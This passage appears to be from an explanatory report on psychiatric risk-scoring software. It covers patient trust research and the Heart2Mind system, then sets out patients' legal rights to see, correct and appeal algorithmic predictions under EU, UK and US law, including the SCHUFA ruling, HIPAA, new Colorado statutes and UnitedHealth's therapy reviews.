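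The psychiatrist George Gillett gave a different reply to Pozzi, arguing that clinicians disbelieved patients long before they had software and that an inaccurate clinician is not obviously better than an inaccurate model. Gillett also suggests that machine learning could help patients convey information. Some models already use patients' self-reports, including one described by Chen and colleagues that predicted suicide attempts better than clinicians alone. A patient's answers then count towards the score even if the clinician would have dismissed them.

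A score might also correct a clinician's prejudice, but only if the model is less biased than the clinician. For example, a nurse who finds a Black patient threatening might reconsider if the software put his risk at 2%. At CAMH, both the model and the nurses raised more apparent false alarms about Black patients than about white patients, at least before adjustment for factors such as police admission. The two studies measured errors differently, so they do not show which was more biased.

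A hospital could let a low score prompt staff to lift a restriction but never let a high score justify one, to try to get the benefit without the harm. The main objection is safety, since the CAMH model missed about two-thirds of incidents and a low score would often be false reassurance. Even with an accurate model, the patient would depend on a low score from the software to be believed.

### What information does to patients' trust

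For *Patient trust in the use of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems* (2024), Perfalk, Bernstorff and colleagues surveyed psychiatric patients online. In May 2023, they invited 6,000 randomly chosen adults being treated by the public psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, and 992 of them, about one in six, completed the survey.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group saw four slides on how machine-learning decision support works and how it might help psychiatric staff. Another saw four slides on how clinicians make decisions without it, and the third saw no slides. All three groups then rated statements about decision-support systems from 0 (totally disagree) to 10 (totally agree).

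The slides on machine learning raised trust by 5% compared with slides on ordinary decisions and by 4% compared with no slides. They reduced distrust by 3% and 4%, respectively. The slides on ordinary decisions had no clear effect, so the content seems to have mattered, not just being shown slides. The effect was clearer in women than in men, and in patients with mood or anxiety disorders than in those with psychotic or other disorders. Perfalk and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was small and might not last, since they measured it immediately afterwards.

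Patients agreed most strongly that it was important to be able to get an explanation of why a model recommended a treatment, with a median rating of 10 out of 10. This suggests that most patients would want to know more, but it does not show how many would challenge a recommendation.

The survey left out patients who were receiving coercive treatment or were under a forensic sanction, such as a court order for psychiatric treatment. An aggression score could harm these patients the most, and they are probably among those who trust the service least.

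More trust is also not necessarily good. The distrust score included patients' concern about errors in their records and their wish to opt out, both of which can be reasonable. If information makes patients less worried without making the tool more accurate, they may be less likely to look for mistakes. A better test would plant an error in an invented record and measure whether information helped patients find it.

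### Heart2Mind

*Heart2Mind* (Nguyen, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the few psychiatric systems designed to be contestable. A chest strap records the intervals between a person's heartbeats for at least 70 minutes. A model then classifies the recording as coming from a healthy person or from someone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

The system explains each result in two ways. One explanation shows which parts of the recording the model attended to, and the other shows which parts most affected its output. Large disagreements between them are a warning. A language model reviews the result and the disagreements, and a clinician can question it through a chatbot before making the final decision.

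The main model was right about 55 of the 60 people in the dataset, half of whom were ill. In the general population, where perhaps 2% of people have one of these disorders, only about 18% of the people flagged by a test with 91.7% sensitivity and specificity would have one. Many psychiatric drugs affect the heart's rhythm, so the model may partly be detecting treatment.

The warnings looked promising in a version of the model that made six errors. Its wrong results averaged seven or more regions of disagreement, compared with fewer than one for its correct results. The best of three language models corrected three of the six errors without changing any correct result.

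In a 2026 version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested the chatbot with 12 people, each of whom judged two recordings. All 12 finished with the correct answer when the main model was right, and 11 did when it was wrong, but eight of those 11 had been right before they consulted the chatbot.

The language model gave the correct answer in both cases, so the test could not show whether people would resist a wrong one. The researchers' measure of success has the same limitation, because it does not score cases where the language model fails to challenge an error. None of the 12 people was a psychiatrist. Seven worked in AI, two in biomedical engineering, two in human–computer interaction and one in cognitive psychology.

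Nguyen and colleagues write that patients as well as clinicians should be able to challenge an AI system, but built the interface for clinicians. The patient supplies a name, age, sex and heartbeat. Ruth could recognise a false history of violence in her record, but few people could spot a mistake in a graph of their own heartbeats. A patient could still say they had been ill that day or had just started a new drug, but would have to rely on the clinician to tell the chatbot.

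## Legal rights to see, correct and appeal an inference

Ruth, the hypothetical patient whom ward software flagged as potentially violent, had her record checked because hospital staff chose to do so. A patient whose hospital refuses has to rely on the law, and in Europe and the United States it is easier to use the law to correct a fact than to overturn a prediction. Ruth could probably make a hospital remove the false history of violence, but she would find it much harder to have a score withdrawn if it was based on true entries.

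### Access and correction in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients in EU hospitals, including detained patients, rights over their personal data. Under Article 15, Ruth could ask for a copy of her data, the source of anything she had not supplied, and the names of those who had received it. The hospital would normally have a month to reply, plus two more if the request was complex.

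Under EU law, a patient does not have to give a reason for requesting her records. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a German patient was entitled to a free first copy of dental records even though the patient wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. But EU countries can restrict access by law. German law, for example, lets a clinician withhold records for serious therapeutic reasons.

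The right to see personal data covers scores as well as the facts behind them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the CJEU treated a profile that the company had generated itself as data the customer could ask to see.

Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. Ruth's "history of violence" is plainly inaccurate, but a prediction is harder to call wrong. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data-protection regulators discussed a similar case, in which a doctor's software places a man in a group likely to develop heart disease and he never develops it. The regulators said the classification was not necessarily inaccurate, because it only described a probability, but that he could add a statement with further information.

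Under the same guidelines, the right of correction covers scores based on wrong data. Ruth could therefore ask the hospital to replace her score of 16.8%, which depended on the false entry. She could not make it delete the corrected score of 6.9% just because she had been calm all week, but she could add a note that the police had come for a welfare check. Under Article 19, the hospital would also have to report the correction to anyone who had received the false entry, such as her family doctor, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

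A month is far too long to wait when a prediction covers the next 24 hours. Article 18 offers a faster remedy in theory, because a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can ask an organisation to stop using the data while it checks. But the organisation may continue if it needs the data to protect someone else's rights. A hospital would surely rely on that exception for an aggression flag, because the flag exists partly to protect staff and other patients.

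### Whether a clinician's review takes a score outside Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In those cases, people have at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

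Hospitals usually say that a clinician, not the algorithm, makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

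The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in what the lender did. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The outcome depended on how lenders used the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A psychiatric score could meet that description on one ward and not on another:

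| How a service uses the score | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Software rejects referrals below a threshold and nobody reads them | Covered, because no person takes part |
| Staff seclude almost everyone the software flags | Probably covered, because the score plays a determining role |
| A clinician reads each record and often departs from the score | Probably not covered |
| A flag prompts a nurse to talk with the patient | Probably not covered, because the effect is slight |

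The Vanderbilt suicide alert would probably fall outside Article 22 if a European hospital used it the same way, since clinicians decided to assess patients after fewer than half of the pop-ups. Low scores may deserve more scrutiny, because if a service reads only the referrals that its software flags as urgent, the software in effect determines how long everyone else waits.

There is a reasonable argument against extending SCHUFA to hospitals that run their own models. The judges were worried about a gap that arose because one company calculated the score and another acted on it. Such a hospital does both, so a court could look only at the clinician's final decision. A routine signature from the clinician would still not be enough, because under the 2018 guidelines the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

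Staff and software may often agree because both are responding to the same symptoms, so high agreement doesn't prove that staff are following the software. But if clinicians recorded their own judgement before seeing the score, then changed it to match the score in nearly every case where the two differed, that would be strong evidence that the score played a determining role.

Hospitals have a strong reason to avoid making decisions that fall under Article 22. They normally process health data under a GDPR provision for medical care, but that provision is not a valid basis for automated decisions under Article 22. Those decisions require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A detained patient may not be free to refuse consent, so a hospital that let software decide on seclusion would probably need legislation specifically allowing it.

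### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, claimed a trade secret and told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it did give her implied that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

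The CJEU held that people subject to automated decisions have a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because they are not concise and intelligible. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

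For Ruth, that might mean a short statement of what her risk would have been without the history of violence, and without the police admission as well. The hospital could still choose a true but unhelpful counterfactual, so a patient should also ask for the underlying data. The judges noted that the general right of access, not the right to an explanation, lets people check whether their data are correct.

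A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out laws like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The same procedure should apply if a hospital says that the weights of its suicide-risk model are confidential. But a hospital can hand over only what it has, so its contract needs to require the vendor to supply the information.

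The ruling covers automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider duty, but the CJEU did not create one. Patients therefore have a right to an explanation of how the software produced the score if clinicians treat it as decisive. If clinicians give the score real but limited weight, patients can still obtain it and the data behind it, but may not be able to demand that explanation.

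EU lawmakers are revising these rules. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22 and let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A hospital might try to use this to refuse a request from a patient gathering evidence for a complaint. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the European Parliament still had to follow. The existing text therefore remains in force.

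### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of the gap because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

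The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used for critical infrastructure. Medical devices usually qualify as high-risk by a different route, to which Article 86 does not apply.

A tool that predicts aggression on a ward, for example, will probably be high-risk if it is a medical device. But Annex III does not mention ward safety, so a secluded patient could not use Article 86. The manufacturer might also argue that the tool protects staff and does not diagnose, predict or treat an illness. If that argument succeeded, the tool would not be a medical device and might not be high-risk.

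Annex III does list systems for triaging emergency patients. Suppose a man in a suicidal crisis goes to an emergency department, and staff rely on software that gives him low priority. If he waits for hours and his condition worsens, he would have the right to ask the hospital to explain what part the software played, even if the software were also a medical device. The secluded patient could not demand such an explanation, although seclusion interferes more seriously with a person's liberty.

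Article 86 gives a patient the right to an explanation, but not to a correction or a second decision. It depends on classification rules that the EU has postponed until December 2027, so patients will probably not be able to use it before then.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and patients still have the right to see their data and have it corrected. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes scoring a person's health or behaviour.

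The new articles allow most automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data remain under stricter rules, which require explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest. These rules are close to the old ones, so the reform changed less for psychiatric patients than for people applying for loans.

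British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after the UK left the EU. If a nurse reads Ruth's notes, speaks to her and then decides on closer observation, that would probably count as meaningful involvement, even if the flag prompted the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts, so the definition could change without a new Act.

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a hospital can also withhold part of a patient's health record if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm to the physical or mental health of the patient or anyone else. An appropriate health professional must make that judgement. A psychiatrist might conclude that a patient who already feels watched would be seriously harmed by learning that software predicts they will be violent.

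The exemption applies only to the information that would cause the harm, not to the whole record. Patients lose the right to see that information but keep the right to correct it, though they cannot easily correct an entry they don't know about. A patient who suspects a false entry could tell the hospital the true facts and ask it to check, or complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator.

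The right to correction is also limited in Britain. The regulator's guidance treats a doctor's opinion as accurate if the record makes clear that it is an opinion and whose it is. If a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the hospital may keep it as a record of what doctors believed at the time, as long as the hospital adds the later findings. The same approach to risk scores would leave the old flag visible beside the correction. This would help a patient prove that a mistake occurred, but the old flag may still influence staff who read the record quickly.

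### HIPAA in the United States

The main American rights come from the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). These rules bind "covered entities", which are health insurers, companies that process health claims, and care providers that handle transactions such as billing electronically. A patient can see and copy the information in a *designated record set*, which includes medical records and any other records the organisation uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. The organisation has 30 days to respond and can extend this once by another 30.

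A suicide-risk score in a patient's chart should fall within this definition, because clinicians use it to decide what to do. A hospital that tested a model without showing clinicians the results could argue that the scores fell outside the definition. A score that a doctor views in a state prescription database, as many do with NarxCare, may not be part of the doctor's own records unless the doctor saves a copy.

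HIPAA excludes psychotherapy notes from the right of access. The exclusion covers only a therapist's notes on the content of counselling sessions, and only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record. It does not cover test results, diagnoses, treatment plans, symptoms or prognosis, so a hospital could not withhold a risk score from a patient merely by filing it with a therapist's private notes.

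In the United States, a licensed health professional can refuse access if access is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of the patient or another person. Emotional or psychological harm is not enough for a refusal on this ground, so an American hospital generally could not withhold a score that would upset a patient without endangering anyone, whereas a British hospital might be able to. The American patient is also entitled to a review by a second professional who took no part in the refusal, although the hospital chooses that person.

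HIPAA also lets patients request an amendment, and the hospital has 60 days to act, which it can extend once by 30 days. It can refuse if the information is accurate and complete, or if another organisation created it. Ruth's hospital could not use the second reason for the history of violence, because its own clerk had created that entry. It could more plausibly defend the score as an accurate record of what the software produced.

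If the hospital refuses an amendment, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must attach to future disclosures of the disputed information. The hospital does not have to rerun the software. It also does not have to write a new explanation, since the right of access covers existing records. Patients can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services but cannot sue under HIPAA. Veterans can sue the VA over access to their records and the correction of errors, because the Privacy Act of 1974 allows such suits against federal agencies.

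### State laws on notice and appeal

Colorado has one of the most detailed American laws on challenging algorithmic decisions, but the law exempts most of the state's hospitals and clinics. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It applies from 1 January 2027 to software whose output, such as a score or ranking, materially influences a decision about access to services including health care, insurance and housing.

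Organisations must tell people that they use such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide if commercially reasonable.

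The act defines that review unusually well. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, be trained for the task, and understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. That would be a good standard for reviewing an aggression flag. But the act expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right of correction, so only the facts behind them can be corrected.

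These duties do not apply to HIPAA-covered entities or to medical devices that the FDA oversees. According to the Colorado Hospital Association (CHA, 2026), hospital leaders on the governor's AI task force secured the exemption for covered entities on the grounds that the 2024 law was not designed for health care. Hospitals need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with their other notices. The main exception is for financial assistance. If software helps decide whether a patient qualifies, the hospital must explain the software's role and how to request correction and, where applicable, human review. The rules do not require a similar explanation when software influences a decision to seclude a patient.

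The exemption covers care providers only if they operate from a location in Colorado. An online therapy company in another state that treats Coloradans could therefore have to follow the full law, even if HIPAA covers it. If its software rejected an applicant, the applicant could request human review. If the company ignored that request, the applicant could not sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

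The timetable is also uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law. The state was still drafting detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general plans to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted a binding grace period because this stated plan does not limit future enforcement.

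California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), which generally excludes non-profit hospitals and medical information that HIPAA already protects. In Texas, practitioners have had to tell patients since September 2025 when they use AI for diagnosis, including for treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. The Texas law does not give patients a right to appeal the recommendation.

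### Whether a detention tribunal would learn of a score

Detained patients can already challenge their detention, whether or not software influenced the decision. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles them to have a court decide speedily whether their detention is lawful. The European Court of Human Rights has also required objective medical evidence of a mental disorder since *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), so a risk score alone could not justify detention.

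In England, a patient detained for assessment can apply to an independent tribunal within 14 days, and the hearing should start within a week of the application. The tribunal includes a judge, a doctor and a specialist member. The patient gets free legal representation, and the hospital has to show that detention is still justified. The tribunal process is much faster than a data request, which can take a month just to produce a copy of the record.

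The tribunal may not learn that a score exists. It receives reports from the patient's psychiatrist, a nurse and usually a social worker. The rules for these reports cover incidents of harm, threats, seclusion and restraint, but not software. A psychiatrist influenced by a flag might write only that the patient presents a high risk of aggression, and the tribunal would take this as a clinical opinion.

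A lawyer who finds the flag in the notes can ask what data produced it, whether anyone validated the tool on similar patients, and how often its flags are wrong. If most of its flags are false alarms, as at CAMH, the tribunal should give this flag little weight. But the hospital can, with the tribunal's permission, withhold a document from the patient if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm, although the lawyer may still be allowed to see it.

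The tribunal can release a patient whose detention is no longer justified. It cannot correct the score, order the hospital to change its software or rule on whether an earlier night in seclusion was lawful. Ruth could not apply to the tribunal because she was a voluntary patient. She would have to use the hospital's complaints procedure or challenge the closer observation in court.

American patients facing long-term commitment also get a hearing, and the Supreme Court held in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that the state must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. The best-known American ruling on a secret risk score is a criminal sentencing case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score although the defendant could not examine how the company had calculated it. The court held that the score could not determine the sentence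 and required reports containing such scores to carry warnings about their limits. A commitment court might take the same approach, but a patient, unlike Loomis, may not know that a score exists.

### UnitedHealth's therapy reviews and insurance appeals

An insurance appeal is closer to a direct challenge to an algorithm, because a refusal to pay is a formal decision with stated reasons. In November 2024, the news organisation ProPublica reported on ALERT, a programme run by Optum, part of UnitedHealth. Its algorithms searched claims for patients who appeared to be having too much therapy and therapists who appeared to be providing too much. Staff then questioned the therapists, and the company could stop paying for further sessions.

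ProPublica reported that the company refused to pay for more than 34,000 therapy sessions, worth about $8 million, in New York alone between 2013 and 2020. Regulators in California, Massachusetts and New York concluded that the programme broke the law. American parity laws require insurers to cover mental health care on terms comparable to those for physical illness, and the company restricted therapy in ways it did not restrict comparable medical care. The legal problem was this unequal coverage, rather than patients' lack of an explanation of the algorithm.

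In 2021, UnitedHealth's companies agreed to pay more than $15 million to settle claims by New York's attorney general and the US Department of Labor, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to stop the disputed reviews in the plans the settlement covered. ProPublica found that the company continued similar reviews elsewhere, including in Medicaid plans for people with low incomes. Different regulators oversee different plans, so a ruling in one state did not protect patients in another.

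Patients in most private plans can appeal to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. Urgent appeals normally take no more than 72 hours at each stage. Patients in many employer plans can also ask for the internal rules that the insurer relied on, which might include the number of sessions that triggers a review. Few people use these rights. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals.

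Appeals also cannot address every effect of an algorithm. If an insurer phones a therapist about a flagged patient and the therapist agrees to fewer sessions, there may be no denial to appeal. A single patient can show that more therapy is necessary, but would struggle to show that the insurer treats therapy more strictly than physiotherapy. Regulators could see the difference because they had records on thousands of people.

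Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, draw the same distinction between individual and collective challenges. They interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design and asked them to consider a French algorithm that flags welfare recipients for possible fraud. They also distinguish court challenges from other channels, such as internal review. A psychiatric patient usually needs a quick individual review, while a group of patients or a regulator is better placed to challenge the tool itself.

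A separate law, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), covers AI that insurers and their contractors use to decide whether care is necessary. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The software must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and must not rely solely on group data. A rule that flagged everyone who had more than a set number of therapy sessions would be hard to defend under that standard. A competent licensed clinician or other regulated professional must also review and approve any denial based on medical necessity.

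The act's wording leaves two uncertainties. First, it takes its definition of an AI system from a section of Colorado law that Senate Bill 26-189 rewrote a few weeks earlier, and that section now defines "automated decision-making technology" instead. Courts will probably treat the two terms as equivalent. The second uncertainty matters more to people on low incomes. The act applies to organisations that manage publicly funded mental health care, but its requirement that a professional approve denials names only a "carrier", meaning an insurer. Those organisations must tell the state whether a human has to approve their denials, which suggests that human approval may not be required.
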